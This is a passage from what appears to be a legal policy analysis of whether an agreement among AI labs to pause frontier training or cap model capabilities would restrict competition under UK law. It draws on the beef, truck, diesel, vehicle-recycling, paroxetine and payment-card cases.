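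A lab could fairly object that this is a poor comparison. The Belgian scheme would have protected the water just as well if every importer could have obtained a label, whereas in a pause the restriction is the safety measure. The older cases also mostly concerned companies that had deliberately blocked trade between member states or fixed prices, and a UK court no longer has a single European market to protect. The beef case is harder to distinguish on these grounds, because it was not about trade barriers, the Court assumed that the companies had acted in good faith, and they meant to achieve their purpose by cutting capacity.

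Both plans also depend on reducing competitive pressure. The beef processors expected this to make them more money, and the labs would expect it to make AI safer, since their main argument for an agreement is that any lab that slowed down alone would fall too far behind the others. The labs therefore cannot easily say that reducing competition is just a side effect.

Official support would not help much either. The Irish government had helped pay for the study, and the minister's task force had urged the industry to carry it out, but Trstenjak noted that the state had not compelled the industry to do so.

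No court finally decided whether the beef plan's purpose could justify an exemption. The High Court had said in 2006 that BIDS did not qualify for one because it had not shown that consumers would get a fair share of the benefit. After the European ruling, the Supreme Court held in 2009 that the plan infringed the prohibition and sent the exemption question back. *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011), published by Ireland's competition regulator, the CCPC, records how the dispute ended. The European Commission intervened in 2010, which it had done in only three earlier national cases, and in January 2011 BIDS dropped its claim and agreed to pay a substantial part of the regulator's costs. The case is therefore strong authority on what counts as a restriction by object, but it gives almost no guidance on what evidence would earn an exemption.

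### Whether training counts as output

The labs would probably say that a pause does not reduce output, because training is an input. Customers pay for answers, working code and subscriptions, and the labs could keep supplying those without limit from models already on sale. They might supply more, because many of the chips used for training can also run models for customers. For six months, people might get faster and cheaper access to the same models.

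This is true, but BIDS made a similar argument and lost. A slaughterhouse is an input too, and the High Court had found that the plan would not reduce total beef production. Trstenjak thought that cutting total capacity was a restriction whether or not it counted as limiting production. She added that an agreement limits production if even one company stops producing under it, whatever happens to the market total.

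The argument also leaves out much of what the labs compete over. Beef improves little from year to year, but a subscriber to an AI service is paying partly for the next model, and a lab that falls behind can lose customers quickly. A pause withholds that model, or at least delays it. Even if a court did not count the model as output, section 2(2) also covers investment and technical development, and training a frontier model is plainly both. Trstenjak treated the supply of innovative products as one of the purposes of competition, and noted that agreements to restrict investment can damage it.

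The CMA takes a similar view in its guidance chapter on joint research and development, where it lists restrictions of technical development among restrictions by object, alongside price fixing and output limitation. It also warns that companies may use a research agreement to delay the launch of products or technologies. But it is referring to agreements whose main purpose is to form a cartel rather than to do research, and the labs would deny that their agreement was a cartel.

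In an example in the same chapter, two companies are each developing a new electronic component. Both have prototypes, both are about 18 months from launch, and nobody else is working on anything similar. They agree to develop only one of the prototypes, jointly. The CMA thinks this would probably restrict competition in innovation, although neither company has sold a single component. It does not say whether the restriction would be by object. But training seems unlikely to fall outside the prohibition merely because it happens before anything goes on sale.

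"Limiting investment and technical development" therefore describes a pause more accurately than "limiting output". The label still matters somewhat in practice, because courts have dealt with agreed cuts in output for decades and have seen fewer agreements to hold back a technology. A pause that looked less like a cut in output would probably need closer examination before a court called it a restriction by object.

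### Training, release and computing power

A halt to releases is the easiest kind of pause to treat as an output restriction. The lab has already paid for a working model that customers would buy immediately, and agreeing with rivals to withhold it is similar to agreeing to leave meat in a cold store. The capability cap is largely an agreement of this kind, with no end date.

A halt to training affects the market less directly. It directly restricts investment and technical development but only probably reduces future output, because a training run can fail or produce a model not worth releasing. Nobody can therefore be sure what customers have lost. The labs' case for more lenient treatment would be strongest for early research and weakest for a nearly finished run.

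A limit on computing power could restrict investment or capacity, depending on which chips it covers. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for training and 40,000 to serve customers. If the labs agree to use no more than 30,000 each for training, this lab has another 30,000 available for customers. Its investment in new models falls, but its current output may rise. If they agree instead to run no more than 70,000 chips each in total, the lab cannot serve many more customers without training less. This limits capacity much as the beef agreement did, and in some ways more harshly, because the Irish companies that stayed were free to expand. An agreement not to build new data centres would restrict both investment and capacity.

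The six-month pause gives each lab its own ceiling, based on its past training, so a lab that is behind cannot catch up by training a larger model. The €11 levy similarly penalised companies for growing beyond their usual volume, but the pause would forbid such growth. The labs could avoid this by setting one ceiling for everyone at the size of the largest model any of them has trained. This would still restrict competition, but it would not preserve the current ranking of the labs.

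### How a pause differs from the beef plan

The beef plan paid companies to leave the industry permanently, whereas the pause would be temporary and unpaid, and every lab would stay in business. Some of these differences matter more in law than others.

The lack of payment is probably the least important difference from BIDS. An agreement can infringe section 2 without any money changing hands. BIDS needed payments because some companies would close for the benefit of the others. In a pause, each lab gets its rivals' restraint in return for its own, and may also save the cost of a large training run while its subscribers keep paying. Payment matters more in cases about agreements to delay medicines, where its size can help show what the parties were really buying.

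The six-month limit is not much better as a defence at this stage. The European Court of Justice held that time limits did not change the beef plan's restrictive object and were at most relevant to exemption. A lab could reasonably reply that those limits applied only to the plan's supporting terms, and that the plan would have scrapped plants and removed companies from the industry, whereas every lab would start again after six months. But the processors had also argued that theirs was a one-off reduction, and that did not help them. Six months is also a large part of the time for which a frontier model stays ahead.

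The labs have a stronger argument in that all of them would stay in the market. The Court's main objection was that BIDS would change the structure of the industry by encouraging competitors to withdraw. A pause would leave the same labs competing for the same customers. It would not by itself keep out a company that had not signed, and such a company might even overtake the four. A court that interprets the object category narrowly, as the CMA accepts it should, could reasonably decide that the beef case does not settle the matter and look more closely at how a pause would work. Trstenjak preferred a broader reading of the category, so her opinion is less persuasive on this point than it was in 2008.

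Even so, the labs could not defend their agreement solely on the ground that they would stay in the market. The €11 levy applied only to companies that stayed, and the Court still found that its object was anticompetitive. The CMA also still cites the beef case as its example of an agreement to limit output, and does not suggest that the case applies only when companies leave.

BIDS could point to a finding that customers would be able to buy as much beef as before at about the same price. The labs' position is weaker in this respect because they could not ask for an equivalent finding about their models. If customers received the same models on the same dates, the pause would have failed.

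## Trucks, diesel cars and vehicle recycling: agreed limits on technology

The Irish processors agreed to close plants. The closest precedents for agreeing to hold back a technology come from vehicle makers. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers partly for coordinating when to introduce cleaner engines, and in 2021 it fined carmakers that had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The CMA relied on the diesel decision in 2025, when it fined carmakers for agreeing not to advertise how recyclable their cars were. Of these agreements, the truck makers' timetable is the closest to a development pause, and the limit on exhaust cleaning is the closest to a capability cap.

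### The truck makers' timetable

MAN, Daimler, DAF, Iveco and Volvo/Renault colluded over medium and heavy trucks from 1997 to 2011. Vestager (2016), in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on decision to fine truck producers €2.93 billion*, put their combined share at about nine in every ten such trucks sold in Europe. According to the European Commission (2016), they coordinated on:

- gross list prices, the factory prices from which the rest of a truck's pricing starts;
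- when to introduce the technology that each new European emission standard required, from Euro III to Euro VI;
- passing the cost of that technology on to customers.

A Euro standard limits exhaust pollution and sets a date from which new trucks must comply. Suppose the date is October and one maker has a compliant engine ready in January. It could sell cleaner trucks for nine months before the standard requires it, perhaps to haulage firms whose own customers care about pollution. If all the makers have agreed to wait until October, they still meet the standard on time, but no customer can buy a cleaner truck early and no maker has to worry that a rival will sell one first. The six-month pause would work in much the same way.

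The timetable alone may not prove much, because it was linked to prices. Suppose a cleaner exhaust system adds €3,000 to the cost of a truck. A maker that fits it early must absorb the cost or charge more than rivals still selling the old model. If they all switch in the same month, each can add the €3,000 with less fear of being undercut. The Commission treated the three subjects as parts of one infringement and does not appear to have ruled on whether the timetable would have been unlawful without the rest.

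The Commission later reduced the diesel carmakers' fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting production, markets, technical development or investment. This suggests that it thought the truck decision had left open whether collusion on technology alone was enough for an infringement.

The CMA could still cite the truck decision for the modest point that competitors should each choose their own launch dates. The decision would help the CMA more against a halt to releases than against the six-month pause, which stops only training. It would help much more if the labs also discussed what to charge for their existing models. With no larger model coming, each lab would have less reason to cut its prices, and discussing this would closely resemble the truck makers' discussions of cost.

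### The carmakers' tanks

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue can mean cleaner exhaust, but it also empties the tank sooner. A carmaker therefore has to balance cleaning against the size of the tank and the distance between refills:

tank size = distance between refills × AdBlue used per kilometre

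The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of the official summary, says that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km. For most carmakers this meant tanks of 8 to 10 litres, assuming that a car used 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 km. Small tanks saved weight, which reduced fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, and they left more room for other parts.

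But fixing the tank size and the range also limits how much AdBlue a car can use on average. A car that used 1.5 litres per 1,000 km would need a 15-litre tank to travel 10,000 km, or a refill of a 10-litre tank after about 6,700 km. The companies knew that in some real driving conditions more AdBlue could clean the exhaust beyond the legal standard, and they signalled to one another that they would not aim for this. They also exchanged information about tanks, ranges and assumed consumption in particular models. Like the truck makers, they discussed timing, specifically whether to sell cars that met new standards before those standards became compulsory.

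The carmakers never carried out the plan. Their tanks stayed much larger than the sizes they had discussed, and at a meeting on 1 October 2014 they confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform size. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group maintained that the talks had no influence on its products. It added that the Commission had found no sign of collusion in a separate scandal over illegal software that some carmakers used to cheat emission tests.

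The Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced Volkswagen's fine by 45% for cooperating, and reduced both fines by 10% because the companies settled. A further discount for the novelty of the case reduced BMW's fine by about €93 million.

Earlier EU cartel decisions had all involved more familiar conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets or customers, according to DieselNet. The Commission reasoned that carmakers compete on how well a car cleans its exhaust and how often the driver has to refill it. By agreeing on tanks and ranges, and signalling that they would not exceed the legal standard, the companies removed the uncertainty about what their rivals would do. Each could stop there without fearing that a competitor would launch and advertise a cleaner car.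 The Commission, as quoted by EUbusiness, called this "an infringement by object in the form of a limitation of technical development".

The Commission treated uncertainty about technology much as cartel law treats uncertainty about prices. A company improves its product partly because a rival might improve first. Once rivals have told each other that they will not, much of the pressure to improve disappears. The Commission therefore did not have to measure how much dirtier the air became, and the fact that the companies never fitted the small tanks did not help their case.

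The Commission's preliminary charges included a claim that the companies had delayed introducing particle filters for petrol cars, which is closer to a pause, according to Auto Express' *EU accuses BMW, Daimler and VW of emissions collusion*. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) explains that the Commission dropped this claim for lack of evidence. It therefore did not rule either way on agreed delay.

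### The standing of the Commission's decisions in the UK

The section 60A duty to have regard to older Commission decisions covers the truck decision but not the diesel one, so the truck decision has more formal weight even though it is less relevant.

The diesel decision has an unusual link to the UK because the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU let the European Commission finish proceedings it had opened in 2018. The Commission called it a "continued competence case" and said that the UK would receive a share of the fine. This status might matter to British drivers who want compensation from the carmakers, but it does not appear to give the Commission's reasoning any authority over a UK court in a case about other companies. The carmakers admitted their involvement and settled, so no court seems to have tested that reasoning, though the CMA has still relied on it.

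### The recycling agreements

The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) concerns two agreements among carmakers about old vehicles. The law required manufacturers to make cars at least 85% recyclable and to tell customers about recyclability. From May 2002 to September 2017, the carmakers agreed not to advertise that their cars exceeded this minimum. From 2007, all of them except Renault also agreed not to tell customers how much recycled material their cars contained.

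The carmakers set out the understanding in the ELV (end-of-life vehicle) Charta, which was partly intended to "avoid a competitive race". Their trade associations helped to maintain it. When Renault advertised how recyclable its cars were, other manufacturers objected, and Renault appears to have agreed to remove the claims. In 2017 a Jaguar Land Rover employee wrote to a colleague about the advantages of getting ahead of competitors on recycled plastic, and mentioned a "gentleman's agreement" not to publish the figures.

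Carmakers must offer to take back worthless old cars free of charge, and they usually hire other companies to do it. In the other agreement, which ran from April 2004 to May 2018, eight manufacturers, later joined by others, agreed not to pay these companies for recycling the cars. The CMA called this a buyers' cartel because the manufacturers had in effect fixed the price of the service at zero.

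The fines totalled £77.7 million, according to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*. Ford paid the most, at £18.5 million, followed by Volkswagen at £14.8 million. Mercedes-Benz paid nothing because it had reported both agreements. Ten manufacturers and two trade associations admitted their involvement, gave up their right to appeal and received a 20% discount for settling. Several received further reductions of 25% to 45% for cooperating. On the same day, the European Commission fined carmakers and a trade association about €458 million over similar conduct in the EU, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission and CMA issue fines in end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel settlements*.

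About £62 million of the UK fines were for the advertising agreement and £16 million for the agreement on price. When setting a fine, the CMA generally starts from a company's turnover in the affected market, and people spend far more on new cars than on scrapping old ones. An agreement that doesn't concern prices can therefore lead to a larger fine than one that does. For a capability cap, the relevant turnover would presumably be the labs' UK sales of AI models.

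The CMA classified both agreements as restrictions by object and made no finding about their effects. It accepted that recyclability may not have been important to many buyers. It was enough that some buyers might have cared, and that the manufacturers' silence might have delayed more buyers from coming to care. The manufacturers would also have had less reason to invest in exceeding the minimum. Some of them produced evidence that they had kept investing anyway, but the CMA did not find it necessary to assess that evidence.

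To support this classification, the CMA cited the diesel decision as an example of an agreement that limited technical development. It acknowledged that the recycling case differed because it had found restrictions only on what the manufacturers told customers about their cars, not on the cars' characteristics. The recycling decision is therefore an advertising case, and the CMA approved the diesel reasoning only as support for it. But the CMA's guidance is consistent with that reasoning. The CMA regards an agreement between competitors that limits their ability or incentive to exceed an environmental goal as a likely restriction by object, and takes a similar view of a common understanding not to market products that go beyond what regulations require.

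### A test-score cap

Suppose the four labs set their capability cap at 70 out of 100 on an agreed test of reasoning and programming. The best models on sale score 65, and one lab has just finished a model that scores 80. Under the cap, that lab must withhold the model from sale or sell a weaker version that scores no more than 70.

The test measures something much closer to what customers pay for than exhaust cleaning was. Businesses choose AI models for how well they work, whereas few people choose a car for how well it cleans its exhaust. The carmakers knew that they could clean exhaust better, and in this example one lab has already built a better model, which scores 80. By agreeing on a maximum score, the labs reduce their uncertainty about what their competitors will release next. A lab whose own model scores 69 no longer has to worry about competing with the better model, and might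 move some of its research budget into marketing.

Labs that agreed to a capability cap could still compete in other ways below it, but that would not distinguish them from the carmakers. The Commission accused the carmakers of coordinating only on technical matters, not on prices, costs or quantities.

The cap is also stricter than the diesel agreement. The carmakers signalled what they would not aim for and then built larger tanks than they had discussed, whereas the labs would agree to an exact limit with no end date. If one lab broke the agreement and released its better model, that would not undo the infringement, because companies are liable for a restrictive agreement even if they cheat on it.

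The labs could argue that the cap does not restrict research, since any of them may train a model that scores 90 and continue technical development in private. This does make the cap less restrictive than a cap on training would be. But the CMA thought that carmakers had less incentive to invest in improvements they could not advertise, and the labs could not even sell theirs.

Limiting an input instead of a score would not help much either. The carmakers' agreement was in litres and kilometres, and the Commission worked out what those numbers meant for exhaust emissions. A competition authority could do the same with a limit on computing power or with OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity.

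The labs' explanation for the cap might count against them. The CMA treated the carmakers' wish to avoid a "competitive race" as evidence that they saw recyclability as something they might compete on. AI companies have said for years that they are in a race, and this is one of their main arguments for slowing down, so they would find it hard to deny that they compete on capability.

A narrower cap would be easier to defend. If the test measured only how much a model helps an amateur make a nerve agent, the cap would restrict competition very little, because almost no legitimate customer pays for that help. But many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that can break into a computer system can also find weaknesses for the system's owner to repair, and security companies will pay for this. The CMA also required little evidence of demand in the recycling decision, where potential interest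 from some customers was enough.

### Whether it mattered that the carmakers held back something good

The labs can answer that the carmakers held back a feature that would have made the air cleaner, whereas the labs would be holding back capabilities they believe could kill people. It would be odd if a rule that stopped companies from polluting more than necessary also stopped them from making a dangerous product less dangerous.

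The Commission does not seem to have based its finding on pollution, which weakens this answer. In *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the carmakers, the European Commission's competition department described the harm as less competition on product characteristics, limited technical development and less choice for customers. An agreement to limit quieter engines or more comfortable seats could cause the same harm. The small tanks would also have reduced fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, and the Commission recorded this environmental benefit but still found a restriction by object.

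Most of the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to other people who breathe the air, while the driver has to put up with a larger tank or more frequent refills. The Commission nevertheless treated exhaust cleaning as something on which carmakers compete for customers. With the cap, customers want the stronger model and outsiders bear much of its risk, so the CMA would find it easier than the Commission did to show that customers lose something.

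In the recycling case, the CMA was concerned that buyers could not compare cars properly and that manufacturers felt less pressure to improve them. It also remarked that greater investment "may have been in the wider public interest", but it did not base its finding on that.

Still, the authorities in these cases did not have to choose between competition and safety, because more competition would probably have produced cleaner exhaust and more recycling. They also did not have to consider a credible claim that the improvement was itself dangerous. A UK court could reasonably say that the diesel decision does not settle cases where competition makes a catastrophe more likely.

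The labs might go further and argue that a model nobody can control is not "technical development". This argument would probably fail. It would let rivals decide among themselves which improvements count as progress, and most industries can find some danger in a product they would rather not develop. The beef case also leaves good purposes to the exemption stage. The labs would do better to argue the danger of the models at that stage, or under the legitimate-objective doctrine, because a court could then ask how likely the harm is and whether the cap would prevent it.

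The distinction also assumes that stronger models are more dangerous, which may not be true of every model. A model that scores 80 might be better than its predecessors at refusing harmful requests or at spotting attacks on a hospital's computers. If the cap kept that model off the market, the labs would be holding back a safety improvement, and their position would be very close to the carmakers'.

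### Safety floors and performance ceilings

In the same letter, the head of the Commission's competition department listed a good deal of cooperation between the carmakers that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter is not a Commission decision, but its reasons are specific enough to be useful to AI labs.

| What the carmakers did | Why the department did not object | A possible equivalent for labs |
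|---|---|---|
| Wrote joint specifications for SCR parts | These were minimum requirements, and each company could ask for more | Minimum security for model weights |
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up for its own cars, and the shared part did not appear to limit cleaning | Shared software for running safety tests |
| Concentrated joint development on liquid SCR | Each company could still develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one safety method |
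| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning | A common format for reporting incidents |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Customers did not appear to choose cars on this basis | A standard warning about unreliable answers |
| Planned a supply network for AdBlue | The cars needed one, provided that companies shared data on demand only in anonymous, combined form | Pooled statistics on misuse |

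The joint specifications illustrate the difference between a floor, which every company must reach and may exceed, and a ceiling, which none may exceed. If the four labs agree that outside experts must spend at least 30 days trying to misuse a model before its release, any lab can allow 60 days and advertise the fact. If they agree to allow no more than 30 days, they have set a ceiling on safety, just as the test-score cap sets a ceiling on performance.

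The carmakers got into trouble by treating a legal minimum as a maximum, and AI labs could do the same with safety. Suppose a law required models to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with weapons. If labs agreed to stop at 95% because further improvement was expensive, they would repeat the diesel agreement. If they agreed only not to advertise a higher refusal rate, they would repeat the recycling agreement, even if they meant to avoid frightening the public about one another's models.

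An agreed minimum safety standard can also act as a cap on capability. Suppose the labs agree that no model scoring above 70 may go on sale until its safeguards pass a further test. If a lab can pass with enough work, it has a reason to build better safeguards and get to market first. If no known safeguard can pass, the agreement caps every model on sale at 70. OpenAI's proposed limits, which also depend on adequate safeguards, could have either effect. A court would probably ask whether a lab could meet the condition by its own efforts, and who decides that it has. An independent evaluator with published criteria would be safer than a committee of rivals, who benefit when a competitor fails.

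Even a genuine minimum standard can restrict competition if only the largest labs can afford to meet it. The four could reduce that risk by letting smaller companies help write the standard and by allowing more than one way to comply.

The competition department also did not object to the carmakers preparing a common position on future emission laws, as long as they did not use the discussions to coordinate their conduct in the market. Labs could probably ask Parliament together for a statutory cap on the same basis. They would lose that protection if they began to observe the cap among themselves before Parliament acted.

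## Paroxetine: agreed delay, and evidence that casts doubt on harm

The paroxetine case is the main UK authority on agreed delay because it concerns companies that took money to keep a new product off the market, whereas the carmakers' agreements concerned products they were already selling. The European Court of Justice set out the law in *Generics (UK) Ltd v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), and the CAT applied it in *Generics (UK) Limited v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021). Both courts also considered when evidence of an agreement's benefits can prevent it from being classified as a restriction by object. Such evidence may be the labs' best chance of avoiding that classification.

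### What GSK paid for

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold paroxetine, an antidepressant, in the UK under the name Seroxat. Its patent on the active ingredient expired in January 1999, but GSK still held later patents, including one on particular forms of the ingredient and the process for making them. Several companies were preparing to sell cheaper generic versions. GSK sued two of them, Generics (UK) (GUK) and Alpharma, for infringing its later patents. The outcome of both cases was uncertain. While they continued, a court temporarily barred GUK from selling its version, and Alpharma promised not to sell its own.

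GUK settled on 13 March 2002, the day before the trial was due to start. GSK agreed to buy GUK's stock of paroxetine for $12.5 million, pay up to £0.5 million of its legal costs and give it a "marketing allowance" of £1.65 million a year. In return, GUK dropped its challenge and kept its own paroxetine out of the UK. It could sell 750,000 packs of GSK's paroxetine instead. Alpharma made a similar deal that November. GSK agreed to pay £0.5 million towards Alpharma's legal costs, £3 million for preparing its launch, and £100,000 a month for a year. GSK agreed to pay generic suppliers £50 million altogether, according to the CMA's *CAT upholds infringement decision for pay for delay pharma deals*.

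In December 2003 a judgment in another company's case opened the market to generic versions. Within two years the price of Seroxat had fallen by about 60%. The CMA fined the companies £44.99 million in 2016, and they appealed to the CAT, which put ten questions to the European Court of Justice. The Court answered on 30 January 2020, the day before the UK left the EU. In May 2021 the CAT dismissed the companies' remaining challenges to liability.

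### How the courts tested the payments

The European Court of Justice accepted that the patent disputes were genuine. A generic company may weigh up its chances in court, decide that it will probably lose, and settle. The Court held that such a settlement is not always a restriction by object, even if some money changes hands. A court therefore has to work out what the money was for, in three steps:

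1. It adds up everything of value that the patent holder gave, including benefits other than cash, such as the profit on a supply deal.
2. It takes off whatever has a proven and legitimate explanation, such as legal costs or goods actually supplied.
3. It considers whether the remainder was large enough to persuade the generic company to stay out of the market.

The remainder need not exceed what the generic company would have earned by winning. Suppose a company has an even chance of winning and would make £12 million if it did. Most companies would accept an offer of £7 million instead. If the only explanation for such a payment is that both sides would rather not compete "on the merits", the agreement is a restriction by object.

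The CAT found that this explained GSK's payments. The "marketing allowances" had nothing to do with marketing, and GSK had paid well over cost for GUK's stock. GUK and Alpharma settled because GSK's terms were commercially better than continuing the litigation, not because they expected to lose.

The drug companies also argued that they had not been competitors, since neither GUK nor Alpharma was selling its own paroxetine in the UK. The European Court of Justice held that a company outside a market is a potential competitor if it has a firm intention and the ability to enter, and faces no insurmountable barrier. The court considers the steps the company has taken, such as obtaining approvals, building up stock or challenging a patent. Frontier labs already compete, but much of that competition is over models that do not exist yet, and a court could apply similar reasoning to them. A lab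 that has reserved the chips and assembled the data for its next training run is clearly preparing to compete with the resulting model, while one whose chief executive has only talked about a much larger model may not be.

### The benefits that were too small

The drug companies said that their agreements had helped patients and the NHS. GUK and Alpharma sold packs supplied by GSK, which lowered the average price of paroxetine by up to 4% and improved the labelling of some packs. The European Court of Justice held that a court must consider such pro-competitive effects when it looks at an agreement's context. The effects must be proven, relevant, specific to the agreement, and significant enough to create a reasonable doubt about whether the agreement does sufficient harm to competition.

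This only determines how the authority must prove its case. The Court said that it does not involve weighing good effects against bad. If companies raise a reasonable doubt, the authority has to prove the agreement's effects, but the doubt does not show that the agreement is lawful.

GSK had capped the number of packs available to GUK and Alpharma, so they had little reason to compete with it on price. According to the European Court of Justice's summary of the CAT's findings, the deals had produced a "controlled reorganisation of the market" rather than competition. The CAT went on to find the benefits too small to create a reasonable doubt about harm.

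The CAT also compared these deals with patent settlements in which the patent holder lets the generic company enter before the patent expires. Those are compromises too, but they give patients and the NHS lower prices sooner. GSK's deals kept the price almost where it was and divided the profit among the companies. A similar distinction could apply to agreements between AI labs. If each lab may release a model as soon as it passes a published safety test, customers still benefit from a lab's success in making its model safe, whereas if the labs agree to release nothing until June, customers gain nothing from a lab being ready in March.

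### Two warnings from payment cards

The paroxetine judgment came between two judgments on payment cards in which companies accused of restricting competition by object did better. A UK court would normally follow both payment-card judgments.

In *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB)* (2014), an association of French banks had introduced charges for certain members, including new ones and those that issued cards without signing up enough shops to accept them. The European Commission called this a restriction by object, and the EU's General Court agreed. The European Court of Justice held that the General Court had made a legal error, because it had explained why the charges could restrict competition but not why they were harmful enough that the Commission did not need to examine their effects. According to CMS's *EU Rulings on Cartes Bancaires and MasterCard Cases*, the charges were at most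 meant to make some members contribute financially, which is not anticompetitive by nature.

The facts of *Budapest Bank* (*Gazdasági Versenyhivatal v Budapest Bank Nyrt. and Others*, 2020) looked worse for the companies. Hungarian banks had agreed on a single level for interchange fees, which a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on each card purchase, and this resembled ordinary price fixing. But the agreement might have stopped fees from rising higher, or increased competition between Visa and Mastercard in other respects. The Court held that, if so, the authority had to examine the agreement's effects.

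The Court added that an authority needs enough experience of a type of agreement to know that it is harmful by nature. According to Allen & Overy's *ECJ tightens preconditions for finding by object antitrust law infringements*, this experience must be "sufficiently solid and reliable". The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Bobek, had questioned whether the Commission's earlier decisions and a judgment about MasterCard were enough.

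*Case C-228/18, Budapest Bank* (2020), a commentary on the competition law blog Chilling Competition, combines that judgment with the paroxetine one. On its reading, which would strongly favour the labs, an authority must show that an agreement has no plausible purpose except to restrict competition. The companies can respond with economic analysis or by pointing out that nobody has reliable experience of such agreements.

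### Why safety may not be a benefit to competition

The reasonable doubt has to be about harm to competition. If the labs proved that their six-month pause would halve the chance of a catastrophic accident next year, that would be an enormous benefit, but it would not show that they compete harder or that their customers get cheaper or better models. In the card and paroxetine cases, the companies relied mainly on lower prices, lower fees and stronger competition in other respects. The labs would be relying on greater safety, and they want to limit competition because it does not normally provide that.

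A pause could have some effects that count as benefits to competition, such as lower prices if the labs used their spare training chips to serve customers. But the paroxetine companies proved a price reduction of up to 4% and still lost, so a similar reduction for existing models would probably not be enough if customers had to wait for a much better one. The labs might also publish their safety tests, which would benefit competition by helping businesses compare models and giving the labs a reason to compete on safety. But the labs could publish those tests without pausing.

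A more ambitious argument is that if a model caused a serious accident and governments responded by shutting down AI services, there would be no competition left to protect. The argument makes sense, but the labs would have to prove each step, including what governments would do. The European Court of Justice rejected the pro-competitive effects claimed by the paroxetine companies as "not only minimal but probably uncertain". Preventing a disaster would not be a minimal benefit, but the labs would struggle to show with enough certainty that it would protect competition.

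Customers may also pay for safety. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its data, and six more months of work might produce one. But each lab is already free to do that work and advertise the result. The danger supposed to justify a pause falls mainly on people who are not customers, and a court is more likely to consider their interests under the separate doctrine for public-interest aims.

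### The best case for the pause

The labs would first argue that competition authorities have too little experience with this kind of agreement. Authorities know what happens when rival cement makers agree to sell less cement, but nobody appears to have ruled on an agreement to stop developing a technology because it might become uncontrollable. The closest decision is about diesel exhaust, and the carmakers settled that case. Bobek had doubts about the experience with card fees, even though authorities had investigated them for years, so one settled decision about AdBlue tanks seems too little to rely on.

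GSK's payments also revealed the purpose of its deals, but the labs would pay one another nothing. They could compare themselves to a generic company that settles because it honestly expects to lose, which the European Court of Justice accepted may be lawful. A lab that stops because it fears its next model likewise has an explanation other than a wish to avoid competition.

The terms of the pause could support that explanation. The labs might agree to stop only after a model fails a dangerous-capability test run by outsiders, who would also check that every lab had stopped and could end the pause early. A fixed end date would reassure a court that the labs were not using the pause to avoid competing. The harm is also hard to predict, because a training run can fail. In *Cartes Bancaires*, it was not enough that the charges were capable of restricting competition. The labs would argue that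 this is not enough for a short pause either, and that the CMA should have to find out what customers actually lost.

### The reply

The CMA would say that it has plenty of experience with rivals who agree to keep a better or cheaper product from customers. Only the reason for the pause is new. The paroxetine deals were also new, in that no EU or UK ruling had condemned a settlement of that kind when GSK made them, but the CAT still classified them as restrictions by object.

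The card cases help the labs less than they first seem to. A card network needs both shoppers and shops, and it works only if the banks cooperate, so a court has good reason to look closely at how they share the costs. The four labs can sell AI models without cooperating. They are also one another's closest rivals, and a customer who wants a better model than any of them will sell has few alternatives.

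The lack of payment also helps the labs less than it would help a drug company. GSK's patent might have entitled it to keep GUK out of the market, and the European Court of Justice used the payments to distinguish a genuine settlement from a purchased delay. No lab has a right to stop another from training a model. Without the agreement, all four would be free to compete, so a court may not need evidence of a payment to infer the agreement's purpose. The Court also counted benefits other than money, and each lab would receive a valuable one because the agreement would restrain its three closest rivals.

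The end date is also a weak argument. Alpharma's deal lasted only 15 months, and the company could leave on a month's notice once a generic market formed or GSK lost the relevant part of its patent. Outside verification is good evidence that the labs are serious about safety, but it also makes the restriction more effective.

The Court held that the companies were competitors partly because the outcome of the patent cases was uncertain. Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of producing a better model. Its rivals have to improve their own models in case it succeeds. A six-month pause reduces that chance to zero while it lasts, so customers lose the benefit of this pressure on rivals even if the training run would have failed.

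The hardest question is whether safety counts as a plausible purpose that takes the pause out of the object category. It might if Chilling Competition is right, but that view is hard to reconcile with the rule, confirmed in the beef case, that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also pursues a legitimate aim. When the European Court of Justice referred to "any other plausible explanation", it was considering why GSK had paid its rivals, and did not say it was changing the older rule. A UK court would probably keep to that rule, though the labs' argument is respectable.

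The CMA's reply seems stronger against the cap than against the pause. A lab with a finished model that scores 80 is much like GUK in March 2002, which had stock ready and had agreed not to sell it. A court would have more reason to hesitate over a pause on training, especially if a failed safety test triggered it and outsiders controlled how long it lasted. The plain six-month pause has neither feature and would be harder to defend.

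The CMA could argue restriction by effect as an alternative, as it did against GSK. In the paroxetine case, the Court held that it was enough for the CMA to establish the realistic possibilities for what the generic companies would have done without the agreement. The CMA did not need to prove that they would probably have won in court. Likewise, it would not have to show that a better model would probably have appeared during the pause.

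### A promise to stop competing and assist

*AI & Antitrust* (2021), a law journal article by Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, an AI policy researcher, considers several arrangements close to a pause. The article, which shares its title with the US Chamber of Commerce's publication, concerns EU law and appeared a few months before the Commission's diesel decision.

They gave the most attention to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to artificial general intelligence and assist it instead. If OpenAI made the promise independently, the promise alone is not an agreement. But if other labs responded by publishing similar promises, an authority might treat the exchange as a common understanding. The labs could then be infringing the law from the time of the exchange, even if nothing ever triggered the promises.

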